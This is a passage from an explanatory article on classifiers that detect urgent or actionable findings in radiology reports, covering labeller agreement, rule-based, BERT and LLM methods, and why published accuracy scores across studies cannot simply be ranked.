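The Royal College told HSIB in October 2019 that it would gather evidence by the end of that year and publish guidelines in autumn or winter 2020. It warned that the guidelines would be of limited use without digital systems to apply them. They came out in October 2022, about two years late.

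Another recommendation was for the national patient safety team to get hospitals to monitor whether clinicians acknowledged alerts. NHS England and NHS Improvement told HSIB that the team would act once the Royal College and its partners had published their definitions. It is hard to see why monitoring had to wait for those definitions, since radiologists were already sending alerts and hospitals could have checked whether anyone acknowledged them.

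The Academy of Medical Royal Colleges, in *HSIB investigation into failures in communication or follow-up* (2019), had already backed monitored acknowledgement in every local organisation, with each choosing its own process. It also wanted the Care Quality Commission to examine these arrangements during inspections. When the guidelines appeared, they gave England a common set of code words, but there was still no national system to make sure that somebody responded to them. Raman Uberoi of the Royal College of Radiologists wrote in the foreword that there was "no robust nationwide system available or currently being planned".

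### How often do two radiologists agree?

Vague definitions affect classifiers more directly, because people have to turn the definitions into labels. The two radiologists in Rotterdam, who had five and eight years' experience, discussed the American lists together before they started labelling. The table shows their separate labels for the 1,000 randomly chosen test reports, with the three categories grouped as "actionable".

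| | Second radiologist: actionable | Second radiologist: not actionable | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| First radiologist: actionable | 252 | 45 | 297 |
| First radiologist: not actionable | 87 | 616 | 703 |
| Total | 339 | 661 | 1,000 |

They agreed on 868 reports, or 86.8%. Most reports contain nothing actionable, so two people would often agree even if they were guessing. Researchers correct for this with a statistic called kappa.

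Suppose the two radiologists had handed out their labels at random, but each had marked as many reports as they really did. They would both have marked a report as actionable 10.1% of the time (0.297 × 0.339) and both left it unmarked 46.5% of the time (0.703 × 0.661). Agreement by chance would therefore have been about 56.5%. Kappa is the improvement on chance, divided by the largest improvement possible:

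kappa = (86.8 − 56.5) ÷ (100 − 56.5) = 0.70

A kappa of 0 means agreement is no better than chance, and 1 means it is perfect. Visser and colleagues describe their kappa as moderate. When the radiologists also had to agree on the category, agreement fell to 81.2% and kappa to 0.62.

The disagreements were mostly about the least urgent findings. In 94 of the 132 reports, one radiologist saw a category 3 finding and the other saw nothing actionable. *Automatic detection of actionable findings and communication mentions in radiology reports* attributes most of these to words in the American lists, such as "probable", "suspected" and "clinically significant", which the two radiologists could interpret differently. In the other 38, one saw a category 2 finding and the other saw nothing actionable. Most of those disagreements were about whether the finding was already known, which the radiologists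 had to guess from the wording because they could not see the patient's earlier reports.

One radiologist put 13 reports in category 1 and the other put 25, with 12 in common. They never disagreed, though, about whether a category 1 finding was actionable at all.

This makes it hard to say what a good score for a classifier would be. If the second radiologist were scored against the first radiologist's labels, as a classifier would be, the second would have a recall of 85% (252 of 297) and a precision of 74% (252 of 339). Few people would consider the second radiologist incompetent because of these scores. The actual reference standard was the set of labels the two later agreed on, which doesn't show which reports were hard to judge.

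One of the radiologists later reviewed the 325 reports with an agreed actionable finding, taking into account why the doctor had ordered each scan. For example, a report of pneumonia doesn't need a phone call if the doctor already suspected it because the patient had a fever and a cough, but it does if the doctor suspected a pneumothorax instead. The radiologist judged 230 of the 325 reports not to be actionable, which would cut the share of actionable reports from 32.5% to 9.5%. Only one person did this, so it isn't clear how far another radiologist would have agreed.

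### Why was agreement so much higher at Dartmouth?

At Dartmouth, two radiologists labelled 2,124 reports by whether they needed prompt communication, and agreed on all but about 11 (99.5%). About half the reports were positive, so agreement by chance would have been about 50%, which gives a kappa of roughly 0.99.

The choice of reports probably made the task easier. Half already carried an "unexpected" or "communicated" tag in the hospital's imaging system, so the sample contained many cases that a radiologist had already considered worth raising. The rest were selected at random from the other reports. Some of the tagged reports may also have included a note of the phone call, which would have given both readers a strong hint.

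But this can't be the whole explanation. The Rotterdam team's training set also mixed flagged and unflagged reports, with 306 that the reporting radiologist had labelled as actionable and 1,000 drawn at random from the rest. Agreement on this set was 86.6%, almost the same as in the purely random sample.

The two hospitals seem to have used different standards for labelling reports. In Rotterdam, the labellers applied an outside list that included many findings their colleagues had not flagged. They labelled 555 reports in the training set as actionable, and at least 249 of the 1,000 unflagged reports must have been among them. At Dartmouth, 1,062 reports had a tag, and the radiologists marked 1,049 reports as needing prompt communication. Meng and colleagues say they expected this balance because of how they chose the reports. The similar totals suggest that the labellers largely followed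 the hospital's existing practice, though they do not prove that the tagged reports were the same ones the radiologists marked. If the labellers did follow existing practice, they would have had few of the borderline category 3 findings that the Rotterdam radiologists disagreed about.

High agreement is useful if a hospital wants software to reproduce what its radiologists already do, but it does not show that they were flagging the right findings. If nobody at a hospital normally calls about small lung nodules, two of its radiologists can agree perfectly that such a report needs no call.

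### A classifier learns a local policy

Some researchers write their own definition. Wataya, Miura and colleagues (2024), in *Comparison of natural language processing algorithms*, knew of no generally accepted scale of report importance, so they devised a five-point one for head CT reports at Osaka University Hospital. It runs from 0, for no findings, to 4, for new or urgent findings that need further examination or treatment. Four radiologists attended a detailed lecture on the scale, and two of them labelled each report. The two still disagreed on 532 of 3,728 reports (14.3%), and a senior colleague chose between their labels.

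A finding's score depends on how new it is as well as how serious. A new brain haemorrhage scores 4. A known haemorrhage that has grown scores only 3, unless it has grown enough to push brain tissue out of place. A score of 3 means that the patient's next check should be sooner. The American work group counts a known finding as actionable if it is significantly worse. A classifier trained to flag only Osaka's top score could therefore leave some growing haemorrhages unflagged, and a hospital using the American lists would count those as misses even though the software had worked as trained.

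The same goes for a report that describes a 2 cm kidney tumour in a patient whose doctor had asked about kidney cancer. The correct label under the British guidance is "urgent", but the Rotterdam radiologist who took the doctor's suspicion into account might well have decided that nobody needed to call. The two decisions would rest on the same finding but on different assumptions about whether the doctor can be relied on to read the report, which depends on how the hospital works.

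Developers train a classifier to reproduce labels, so it learns these decisions along with the medical vocabulary. It can recognise the words for a kidney tumour in another hospital's reports, but it can't adjust to that hospital's different rules for when to call. The American work group recommended in 2014 that companies build communication systems that hospitals can adapt to local preferences. Hospitals would also have to keep these systems up to date. If Worcestershire had trained a classifier on labels from before February 2024, the classifier would still apply the old aneurysm threshold until somebody updated it.

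## How does software recognise an urgent report?

Suppose the man with the lung nodule comes back two weeks later, short of breath. He has another CT scan of his chest, and the radiologist writes this impression:

> No pneumothorax. Known 2 cm nodule in the right lung, unchanged. New acute pulmonary embolism on the left.

A pulmonary embolism is a blood clot blocking an artery in the lung, and it can kill within hours. A classifier should flag this report because of the embolism and ignore the pneumothorax, which the man does not have, and the nodule, which his doctors already know about. A plain search for alarming words would match all three, so it would also flag a report that contained only the first two sentences. Developers have tried several solutions, from hand-written rules to LLMs.

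### Hand-written rules

A rule-based classifier searches the report for terms on a list and applies rules to decide which matches count. The list has to cover the different ways radiologists describe a finding. For a pulmonary embolism, a developer might search for any word beginning with "embol" within a few words of "pulmonary", which would also catch "emboli in both pulmonary arteries". Such lists grow quickly. In *Out-of-the-Box Large Language Models*, Talati, Zambrano Chaves, Das and colleagues (2025) started with 102 critical findings and had 210 search terms after adding synonyms.

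In the man's report, "pneumothorax", "nodule" and "embolism" would all match, and the rules then have to discard the first two.

Negated findings are common. Weng and colleagues checked 11,480 uses of important keywords in reports from their hospital group in Taiwan and found that 39% were in statements unrelated to any abnormal finding, almost all of them negations. For "pneumothorax", 76% of uses were in such statements, since radiologists often mention it only to rule it out.

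A popular remedy is NegEx, which *Automated Radiology Report Labeling in Chest X-Ray Pathologies* describes as a method based on simple text patterns. It searches for trigger words such as "no" and "without" and treats nearby findings as absent. A short list of triggers covers most cases. In the Taiwanese reports, 95% of the negations that used ordinary words began with "no", "without", "not" or "none".

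Telling where a negation ends is harder. A program like NegEx can misread "No change of tumor" as "no tumor". NegBio, a later program, uses the sentence's grammar to work out which words "no" applies to. It has trouble with shorthand such as "metastasis (−)", which the Taiwanese radiologists often used.

The nodule needs a different kind of trigger. An algorithm called ConText also searches for words that show how old a finding is and how sure the radiologist is about it, so a rule can discard findings that are already known. *Feasibility of Natural Language Processing-Assisted Auditing* describes a trial of this approach on chest imaging reports.

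Developers also have to decide how to handle uncertain findings. They can discard "embolism is unlikely" without much risk, but "cannot be excluded" is harder to handle. Weng and colleagues note that "Liver tumor cannot be excluded by noncontrast CT" only describes a limit of the scan. But if a radiologist writes that an acute infarct (tissue that has lost its blood supply) in the brain "cannot be ruled out", there may be something on the image. A rule that discards both phrases could miss a stroke, while one that keeps both will flag scans on which the radiologist saw nothing wrong.

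In the man's report, the software ignores the pneumothorax because of the word "no" and the nodule because of the word "known". It flags the report because the embolism remains. Its output is yes or no, without a probability, so a hospital that wants to catch more urgent reports has to rewrite the rules. Staff can, however, see exactly which rule produced a flag.

This method needs no labelled training set, but developers have to read a batch of results, correct the rules and try again on a new batch. *Artificial intelligence for chest radiography* describes rule-based software as often cumbersome to design and adjust. The software also won't flag a finding that nobody put on the list.

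### Counting words

The Dutch classifier learns which words matter from reports that radiologists have labelled, so nobody has to write search terms. *Automatic detection of actionable findings and communication mentions in radiology reports* describes how it was trained on the 1,306 reports that the two Rotterdam radiologists had labelled.

The software first converts the text to lower case and splits it into sentences. It then searches for the Dutch equivalents of "not", "no", "without", "known" and "unchanged". Wherever it finds one, it deletes that word and everything after it in the sentence. The first two sentences of the man's report begin with one of these words, so the software deletes them and leaves only "new acute pulmonary embolism on the left".

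This method is crude and depends on word order. If the radiologist had written "2 cm nodule in the right lung, unchanged", the software would have deleted only "unchanged" and kept the nodule. It would have deleted the embolism from "No pneumothorax but new acute pulmonary embolism". The Dutch team accepts that the method may be too simple for other hospitals or languages.

Next, the software reduces each word to its stem, so that "nodule" and "nodules" match, and counts how often each stem appears. Researchers call the result a bag of words. According to Radiology Business' *Accurate AI*, which describes a study of more than 96,000 head CT reports, this approach "discards grammar and context". For example, "new embolism, old fracture" and "old embolism, new fracture" produce identical counts.

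The Dutch team also tried counting pairs and triples of words, which keeps some of the word order. With other choices about preparing the text, this gave 24 combinations, which the team compared by cross-validation. It trained the classifier on nine tenths of the training reports, scored it on the remaining tenth, and repeated this until every tenth had been tested. Single words did best, perhaps because most pairs appear too rarely in 1,306 reports to be very useful.

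The counts go into a random forest, a large collection of decision trees. Each tree is a series of questions such as "Does the report contain 'embolism'?" and, if so, "Does it contain 'new'?". The Dutch forest has 500 trees, each built from a different random sample of the training reports. For every question, the training program selects 20 words at random and uses the one that best separates actionable reports from the others. The trees therefore make different mistakes, which partly cancel out.

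The classifier's score is roughly the share of trees that vote for "actionable". If 410 of the 500 trees voted that way for the man's report, it would score 0.82, and the software would flag it at any cut-off below that. A hospital can change the cut-off without retraining the classifier.

The team deleted every note of a phone call from the reports before training the forest on them. Otherwise the forest might have learned to treat "phoned" as a sign of an urgent finding. It would then have scored well in testing but done worse on the reports that matter most, those where nobody phoned. Meng and colleagues do not mention a similar step at Dartmouth, so their classifier may have learned partly from such notes.

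A random forest can find useful words that no rule-writer would have thought of, but it treats every word as unrelated to every other. If "thrombus", another word for a clot, is rare in the training reports, examples of "embolism" won't help the forest link it to urgency.

### Word vectors and BERT

Word vectors deal with this problem by representing each word as a list of numbers. The Dartmouth team's earlier classifier used a program called word2vec, which gives each word 300 numbers and adjusts them by predicting which other words appear nearby. Words that appear in similar contexts, such as "embolism" and "thrombus", end up with similar numbers. The software can learn these numbers from unlabelled text, so the team used about 2 million old reports from three American healthcare organisations.

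To classify a report, the software combines the vectors of its words into one vector for the whole report. It multiplies this by a set of learned weights to get two scores, *a* for "urgent" and *b* for "not urgent". A formula called softmax turns them into a probability:

P(urgent) = e^a ÷ (e^a + e^b)

If *a* is 2 and *b* is 0, the probability is 7.39 ÷ (7.39 + 1), or 0.88. The team trained the weights on labelled reports.

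Word2vec gives a word the same vector wherever it appears, so "mass" has one vector for both "lung mass" and "low bone mass". BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018, calculates a new vector each time a word appears, as a weighted mixture of that word and those around it. In the man's report, the vector for "pneumothorax" can reflect the "no" in front of it, and the vector for "embolism" can reflect "new". The model learns the weights during training, so nobody has to write a rule for this.

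BERT's training has two stages. In the first, called pre-training, the software hides some of the words in a text and the model predicts them from the rest. If it hid the word "nodule" in the man's report, the model would have to fill the gap in "Known 2 cm … in the right lung, unchanged", where "nodule" is a much more likely answer than "fracture". The hidden word is the correct answer, so nobody needs to label the text.

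Google had already pre-trained BERT on Wikipedia and books. Meng and colleagues pre-trained it for another 12 hours on 31,621 radiology impressions from the same 2 million reports, so that it would learn how radiologists write. They used so few impressions partly because they took only reports with a recognisable "impression" heading. They left out the other sections because BERT needs far more computing than word2vec. Other developers have used much more radiology text. *Natural Language Processing Model for Identifying Critical Findings*, for example, describes a BERT-type model trained on 3 million reports.

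The second stage is fine-tuning, in which the model learns the task from labelled examples. The training program repeatedly adjusts the model to make the correct label more probable. The Dartmouth team used 1,274 labelled impressions, of which 629 needed prompt communication, and fine-tuning took about 20 minutes. The team settled on five passes through the impressions because the model then began to overfit, meaning that it was memorising its training examples and doing worse on 425 others that the team had kept aside for checking.

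BERT divides text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and the Dartmouth version used at most 128 of them. The man's impression has 18 words, so it fits. If his embolism had been the last item in a very long impression, it might never have reached the model. The team tried limits of up to 400 tokens and found that 128 worked best, although most of the remaining errors were in long impressions. BERT's precision was 97.0%, compared with 83.5% for the word2vec classifier.

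Weng and colleagues used ALBERT, a smaller relative of BERT, only to recognise negation. They selected 5,000 reports by searching for words such as "fracture" and "pneumothorax", and a radiologist marked every irrelevant negative or speculative passage in them. ALBERT learned from these reports to label each token as inside or outside such a passage. It also did well on 1,000 other reports that the team had found with different words, such as "tumor" and "bleeding".

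ALBERT can also use one sentence to interpret the next. Weng and colleagues give the example "No CT evidence of large infarct. Suggest MRI to exclude hyperacute infarct". The second sentence sounds worrying by itself, but the first shows that the radiologist has not seen an infarct. NegEx and NegBio process each sentence separately, so they can't make this connection.

The main work in fine-tuning is labelling reports. Health Imaging's *Radiology department automates process for spotting reports with actionable findings* describes how researchers at the University of Tokyo avoided it by using the "actionable" flags that radiologists had already added in their daily practice. However, software trained this way also learns from the reports that the radiologists failed to flag.

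### Giving instructions to an LLM

An LLM has already learned from a huge amount of text, so a hospital can describe the task in written instructions, called a prompt, instead of training the model. Talati and colleagues tried this with GPT-4 and with Mistral-7B, a smaller model that they ran locally. Newer models have since replaced both.

Their prompt asked the model to list critical findings in three categories: true, known or expected, and equivocal (findings the radiologist was unsure about). For the man's report, the model should list the embolism as "true" and, if the hospital counts lung nodules as critical findings, the nodule as "known or expected". It should leave out the pneumothorax.

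The team used 50 reports to compare three ways of writing the prompt. In zero-shot prompting, the model gets only the instructions. In static few-shot prompting, it also gets up to five worked examples, the same ones for every report. In dynamic few-shot prompting, the software picks five examples to suit each report. It turns the report into a vector, as BERT does with words, and finds the labelled reports with the most similar vectors. The man's report might come with examples about other blood clots.

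For true critical findings, the five fixed examples worked better than the tailored ones. They raised a measure of how closely the model's wording matched the correct answer from 0.69 to 0.78. The tailored examples did slightly better for known or expected findings. The team chose the fixed examples for its final prompt and added a request for explanations.

This method needs far fewer labelled reports. The team labelled 252, kept half for the final test and used 77 as a stock of examples. A hospital can also change its policy by editing the prompt. When Worcestershire changed its aneurysm threshold, for instance, staff with an LLM classifier could have typed in the new number, whereas a BERT classifier would have needed new labels and more training. The staff would still have needed to test the new prompt, because changing one instruction can affect other answers.

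The prompt can also specify how the model should treat uncertain wording. *Automated chest X-ray disease screening using large language models* describes a prompt that instructs GPT-4o to count "possible", "likely" and "cannot exclude" as disease, and to ignore negated findings and old abnormalities. The model must answer either "diseased" or "no disease". This prompt was written to sort reports by disease, not urgency, but a hospital could write similar instructions for urgent findings.

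A list of findings has no probability attached, so there is no cut-off to adjust. The hospital can instead choose which categories trigger a flag. If it includes equivocal findings, it will catch more urgent reports and raise more false alarms.

The model sometimes gives no answer. In Talati and colleagues' test, a content filter blocked two of the 125 reports. A hospital would have to pass these reports to a person, because software that treated a missing answer as "not urgent" could miss a report of an embolism.

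### Fine-tuning an LLM

Some hospitals will not want to send patients' reports to an outside company. They can run a smaller LLM on their own computers and fine-tune it for the task, but fine-tuning again requires labelled reports.

In *Weakly supervised language models for automated extraction of critical findings from radiology reports*, Das, Talati, Chaves and colleagues (2025) used an LLM to write training labels. They gave a Mistral model definitions and instructions, in some cases with examples, and had it extract critical and incidental findings from unlabelled reports. They then matched its answers to a standard list of terms. Researchers call these weak labels because nobody has checked each one. The team then fine-tuned Mistral models on the reports and their weak labels.

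An LLM consists largely of big tables of numbers. Fine-tuning every number takes a lot of computing, so the team used low-rank adaptation, which leaves each table as it is and trains a small correction to it. The correction is the product of two narrow tables. For a table of 4,096 by 4,096, or about 16.8 million numbers, the two narrow tables might be 4,096 by 8 and 8 by 4,096. Training then adjusts only 65,536 numbers, or 0.4% as many.

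The fine-tuned models did better than the originals, but their results were still only moderate. They sometimes listed findings that the radiologist had ruled out, and they often made mistakes with old findings that were no longer urgent. The man's report has one of each, the pneumothorax and the nodule, and two simple trigger words were enough to remove them. Weak labels may be part of the reason for these errors. If the labelling model lists "pneumothorax" whenever a report contains "no pneumothorax", a model trained on its labels will probably do the same.

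A stronger model may produce better labels. *Enhancing Disease Detection in Radiology Reports Through Fine-tuning Lightweight LLM* (2025) fine-tuned Llama 3.1-8B, a small model, on synthetic labels, including relatively high-quality ones from the larger GPT-4o.

Another team fine-tuned several small LLMs on 1,906 reports, each labelled as high-priority or not. OC Academy's *LLMs Flag High-Priority Radiology Reports* (2025) defines high-priority reports as those with unexpected findings of high urgency. One model, Llama3 Elyza 8B, had a recall of 93% on a test set in which about half the reports were high-priority, according to ReachMD's *Enhancing Radiology Workflow with AI* (2025). The team also measured performance across a range of cut-offs, which is only possible if the model gives each report a score. A hospital can therefore adjust the cut-off of an LLM fine-tuned in this way, which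 it couldn't do with Talati and colleagues' prompt.

Hospitals can also combine methods. *Who labels best?*, a 2026 study of CT reports on pulmonary embolism, compared rules with LLMs for extracting information. The LLMs matched or outperformed the rules, but applying the rules first and then an LLM worked best. All the reports followed one template, which probably suited the rules, so the result may not apply to free-text reports.

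### Finding urgent reports with no recorded call

Suppose the radiologist ends the man's report with "Discussed with Dr Shah by phone at 14:20". The embolism is just as urgent, but an auditor has less reason to look into the report. The Dutch team's second classifier detects such notes.

One of the radiologists marked every mention of communication in the training reports, 125 of which contained at least one. A program called RIPPER used these examples to produce a short set of rules based on single words. An invented example might be "if the report contains 'phoned' or 'discussed', it records a call". The team preferred RIPPER to another random forest because people can read and correct its rules.

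On the test set, the rules found 37 of the 44 reports with a recorded communication. After studying the errors, the team added four missing words, which raised the total to 43. This figure is probably too favourable, because the team tested the new words on the same reports it had used to choose them.

Other researchers have written the rules themselves. *Automated Detection of Radiology Reports that Document Non-routine Communication* (2010) describes a set of words and phrases that researchers chose after analysing hundreds of reports from a database of 2.3 million. The Dartmouth team chose its keywords by looking for words whose word vectors were similar to that of "communicated".

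Recorded calls are probably easier to recognise than urgent findings, because radiologists describe them in far fewer ways. Rotterdam also had a standard procedure for adding the note. Negation can still cause errors. The Dutch software would reduce "Could not reach the ward by phone" to "could", which correctly leaves no mention of a call. But it would shorten "Phoned the ward, no answer" to "phoned the ward", which wrongly suggests that the radiologist got through.

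An audit combines the two classifiers so that a person checks only the reports that seem to have an actionable finding and no note of a call. With the cut-off set for 80% specificity, the random forest would flag about 390 of the 1,000 Dutch test reports. The communication classifier detected a note in 47. Even if all 47 were among the flagged reports, somebody would still have to check about 345. A cut-off with 90% specificity would reduce this to roughly 220, but the software would then miss about 127 of the 325 reports with an actionable finding.

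If the communication classifier overlooks a note, the reviewer wastes a few minutes on a report that needed no attention. Detecting a note that doesn't exist is worse for the patient, because an urgent report can then drop out of the audit unseen. The Dutch team stressed how rarely its classifier overlooked a note. It was right for 946 of the 953 reports in which it found none. But 10 of the 47 notes it did find were false. An audit can avoid this risk by using software only to find the urgent reports and having people check for the call, which is closer to what *Feasibility of Natural Language Processing-Assisted Auditing* proposed.

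A hospital could also run both classifiers just before the radiologist signs the report. The prompt would then appear only if the report contained an urgent finding and no note of a call, so a radiologist who had already phoned Dr Shah and dictated the note would not see it.

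## How accurate are the classifiers on test reports?

Recent classifiers typically find about 90% of the reports or findings that people labelled as urgent. The share of flags that are correct varies far more, from about 5% to over 90%, mainly because researchers chose their test reports in different ways.

### Recent tests of LLMs

Talati and colleagues tested GPT-4 and Mistral-7B on reports about intensive care patients at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston. They scored 123 reports, excluding two that the content filter had blocked. The models had to list every critical finding and put it in the right category. Carey's *General-purpose LLMs can be used to track true critical findings* defines a "true" finding as new or getting worse, a "known or expected" one as unchanged or improving, and an "equivocal" one as suspected but not definite. The team also used 180 chest X-ray reports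 from Stanford Hospital. Each cell in the table gives precision, then recall.

| Type of finding | GPT-4, Boston | Mistral-7B, Boston | GPT-4, Stanford | Mistral-7B, Stanford |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True | 90.1%, 86.9% | 75.6%, 77.4% | 82.6%, 98.3% | 75.0%, 93.1% |
| Known or expected | 80.9%, 85.0% | 34.1%, 70.0% | 76.9%, 71.4% | 33.3%, 92.9% |
| Equivocal | 80.5%, 94.3% | 41.3%, 74.3% | 70.8%, 85.0% | 34.0%, 80.0% |

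On the Boston reports, GPT-4 missed about one in eight true critical findings, and about one in ten of the findings it listed as true were wrong. Mistral-7B did worse, especially with known findings, where two thirds of its entries were wrong. If some of those wrong entries were new findings, a hospital that chose not to flag known findings would miss them. The prompt may explain part of the gap between the models, because the team developed it using GPT-4.

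The Boston team chose the reports by searching for its 210 terms, so every report contained at least one of them. The recall of 86.9% therefore doesn't cover urgent reports in which the radiologist used none of them.

In *Identification of high-priority radiology reports with unexpected findings* (Umeno et al., 2025), fine-tuned LLMs had a simpler task, deciding only whether a whole report was high-priority. Umeno and colleagues based their definition of high priority on recommendations from the Academy of Medical Royal Colleges, according to OC Academy. ReachMD reports that the best model, Llama3 Elyza 8B, had a recall of 93.2% and a specificity of 89.8% on 176 reports.

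If exactly half of those reports were high-priority, the model found 82 of the 88 high-priority reports and raised nine false alarms, for a precision of 90%. Because these numbers are small, the 95% confidence interval for recall (roughly the range of true values that would fit the result) is wide, from about 86% to 97%.

Das and colleagues had more modest results with Mistral models fine-tuned on 15,000 unlabelled Mayo Clinic reports. They compared the models' lists of critical findings with experts' lists for 80 Mayo reports and 123 from the Boston hospital. One of their measures, Rouge-2, is based on how many pairs of neighbouring words the two lists share. The best model scored 48% on the Mayo reports and 59% on the Boston ones. A correct answer in different words, such as "lung clot" for "pulmonary embolism", can lower the score, so 48% doesn't mean that the model missed half the findings.

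They also reported an F1 score, which many of these studies use to combine precision and recall:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

GPT-4's 90.1% and 86.9% give an F1 of 0.88. A version of the Das classifier built on BioMistral, a model trained on medical text, scored 0.57 on both test sets.

### Rules, BERT or an LLM?

The fairest way to compare types of software is to run them on the same reports. *Automated Detection of Cancer-Suspicious Findings in Japanese Radiology Reports* compared rules with BERT on 900 chest and abdominal CT reports from six Japanese university hospitals. Two doctors labelled a report "high actionable" if it explicitly raised suspicion of cancer, "low actionable" if it raised a less definite concern, such as a growing nodule, and "no actionable" otherwise.

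Averaged over the three labels, the rules had an F1 of 0.883 and BERT had 0.733. BERT's main weakness was its recall, at 67.9% compared with 88.6% for the rules. The team thinks 955 reports were too few to fine-tune it for such a complex task. The rule-based software also did more than match words against a list. Before applying its rules, it used separate modules to pick out each finding, link it to a body part and judge how certain the radiologist was.

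The rules look even better when judged only on whether they flag a report. Based on the published scores, they missed about 10 of the 292 reports with a high or low actionable finding and flagged about 30 of the other 608, for a recall of about 97% and a precision of about 90%. Their recall for the "low actionable" label was only 72.4%, but in more than half of those errors they still flagged the report, at the wrong level.

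The software analyses each report alone, so it would flag the same cancer again after every scan. The team recognises that alerts would be more useful if they were sent only when a finding first appears. The software didn't have to distinguish new findings from known ones to match the doctors' labels, although making that distinction is one of the harder parts of recognising an urgent report.

Fukui, Harada and Nagatani (2026) compared ModernBERT, a newer relative of BERT, with Llama3 Elyza 8B on 1,000 head CT reports. ModernBERT had an F1 of 0.870 when actionable reports made up 14.4% of the training data. Llama reached 0.717 with ten worked examples in its prompt, though its score varied with the order of the examples. Fine-tuning raised Llama's score to 0.853 but took more resources than training ModernBERT.

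ModernBERT's performance fell sharply when the share of actionable reports in the training data was reduced below 5%, and at 2% neither model could detect them reliably. In a set of 1,000 reports, 2% is at most 20 examples, so the problem may have been the small number of examples as much as the percentage.

The LLMs outperformed the rules more clearly in *Who labels best?*, which compared methods of extracting 14 items, such as the location of a clot, from each of 2,923 reports on pulmonary embolism. The rules had an F1 of 0.81. OpenAI's GPT-4.1-mini and Falcon3-10b, a smaller model that a hospital can run itself, both reached 0.98. Eight radiologists doing the same task scored 0.92. Applying the rules first and then an LLM gave 0.99.

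The reference standard favoured the combined method because it counted the rules' output as correct wherever that output fitted the reporting template. Two radiologists reviewed only the 769 of 40,922 entries that did not fit. The bias was probably small, since a check of 400 accepted entries found no errors. A bigger limitation is that the methods were tested on copying facts from a template, which is much easier than deciding whether somebody should phone the doctor.

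These comparisons suggest that a prompted LLM is a reasonable choice for a hospital with few labelled reports, and that a fine-tuned BERT-type model can do better once there are enough examples. The fine-tuned model's advantage may not last, because the LLMs tested all date from 2025 or earlier and newer ones would probably misread fewer reports. Newer LLMs would still be scored as wrong wherever they disagreed with the local definition of "urgent".

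### Earlier classifiers

Hand-written rules had already achieved high scores by 2012, with a mean precision of 96% and a mean recall of 91% in *Automated detection of critical results in radiology reports* (Lakhani, Kim and Langlotz, 2012). These scores are slightly better than GPT-4's for true critical findings in Boston, but the rules covered only a limited set of findings.

Researchers then turned to software that learns from labelled reports. In a 2018 study of more than 96,000 head CT reports, described by Radiology Business, such software achieved an area under the curve (AUC) of 0.966 for critical findings. The AUC is the chance that a classifier gives a higher score to a randomly chosen urgent report than to a randomly chosen ordinary one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect sorting gives 1. The AUC measures performance across all cut-offs, so a hospital can't use it alone to predict how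 many false alarms it will get at the cut-off it chooses.

Meng and colleagues tested their classifiers on 425 reports, 210 of which needed prompt communication. BERT had a precision of 97.0% and a recall of 93.3%, compared with 83.5% and 88.7% for word vectors. BERT therefore raised about six false alarms, and word vectors about 37. Chance could explain the difference in recall but not the difference in precision.

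The Dutch team used a harder test, with 1,000 randomly chosen reports and all three categories of actionable finding. *Automatic detection of actionable findings and communication mentions in radiology reports* reports an AUC of 0.876. With the cut-off set for 80% specificity, recall was 79.1% and precision 64.7%. At 90% specificity, recall fell to 61.0% and precision rose to 74.5%.

The second radiologist found 85% of the reports that the first had labelled actionable. At almost the same precision, the classifier found only 61% of actionable reports. The team describes this gap as "not large", which seems generous. The comparison is imperfect because the reference standards differed, but a difference of 24 percentage points would matter to patients.

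*Automatic detection of actionable radiology reports using bidirectional encoder representations from transformers* (Nakamura, Hanaoka and colleagues, 2021) came closer to everyday conditions by using CT reports from the University of Tokyo Hospital in their natural proportions. The reference standard was the radiologists' own "actionable" tags, which appeared on only 236 of the 27,277 test reports (0.87%).

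BERT found 90.7% of the tagged reports, but its precision was 5.5%, or about 17 false alarms for each correct flag. The published specificity of 92.7% is inconsistent with that precision, since it would imply nearly 10%. On either figure, at least nine in ten flags were false alarms. Logistic regression, a much simpler method based on weighted word counts, did almost as well, with a recall of 87.3% and a precision of 5.6%.

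The 5.5% figure may not be the best that such a classifier could achieve, for two reasons. First, the team chose a cut-off that balanced recall against specificity and ignored precision. A higher cut-off would have produced fewer false alarms but more misses. Averaged over all levels of recall, BERT's precision was about 51%. Second, the hospital had no fixed criteria for the tag. If a radiologist had forgotten to tag an actionable report, the team would have counted a correct flag as a false alarm.

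Nakamura and colleagues also gave the software the text of the doctor's order, but this made no significant difference to BERT and generally made the other methods worse. The order might have been expected to help, since one Rotterdam radiologist changed most of the "actionable" labels after considering why the doctor had ordered the scan. Nakamura's team suggests that radiologists used the tags for too many different purposes, including both findings unrelated to the order and expected problems that needed immediate treatment. Umeno and colleagues also found no reliable improvement from adding the earlier diagnosis or details of the request to the findings, though adding the name of the referring department gave the best result.

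Researchers have since tried to make better use of unlabelled reports. Imon Banerjee of the Mayo Clinic was first author of the 2023 multi-institution study *Natural Language Processing Model for Identifying Critical Findings* and then worked with Das and Talati on their fine-tuned Mistral models.

### Why the scores can't be ranked

The table brings together the main results since 2019. "Share positive" is the proportion of reports that the researchers counted as urgent or actionable.

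| Study | Test reports | What counted | Share positive | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fukui and colleagues | From a set of 1,000 head CT reports | Actionable findings | 14.4% in training data | F1 0.870 (ModernBERT) |
| Talati and colleagues | 123 intensive care reports, chosen by keyword | New or worsening critical findings | Scored by finding | Precision 90.1%, recall 86.9% (GPT-4) |
| Umeno and colleagues | 176 | Unexpected findings of high urgency or severity | About 50% | Recall 93.2%, specificity 89.8% |
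| Das and colleagues | 80 and 123 | Critical findings | Scored by wording | Rouge-2 48% and 59% |
| *Automated Detection of Cancer-Suspicious Findings in Japanese Radiology Reports* | 900 CT reports | Findings suspicious for cancer, new or old | 32% | F1 0.883 (rules) |
| Nakamura and colleagues | 27,277 CT reports | Any finding that the radiologist had tagged | 0.87% | Precision 5.5%, recall 90.7% (BERT) |
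| *Automatic detection of actionable findings and communication mentions in radiology reports* | 1,000, chosen at random | All three American categories | 32.5% | AUC 0.876 |
| Meng and colleagues | 425 | Critical or unexpected findings needing prompt communication | 49% | Precision 97.0%, recall 93.3% (BERT) |

The mix of reports in the test set has the most visible effect on the results. Umeno's model and the Tokyo classifier had similar recall, but Umeno's precision was about 90% and Tokyo's was 5.5%. Umeno's test set had roughly one ordinary report for every high-priority one, while Tokyo's had 115 for every tagged one. Even a classifier that rarely flags an ordinary report will raise many false alarms when it processes so many of them.

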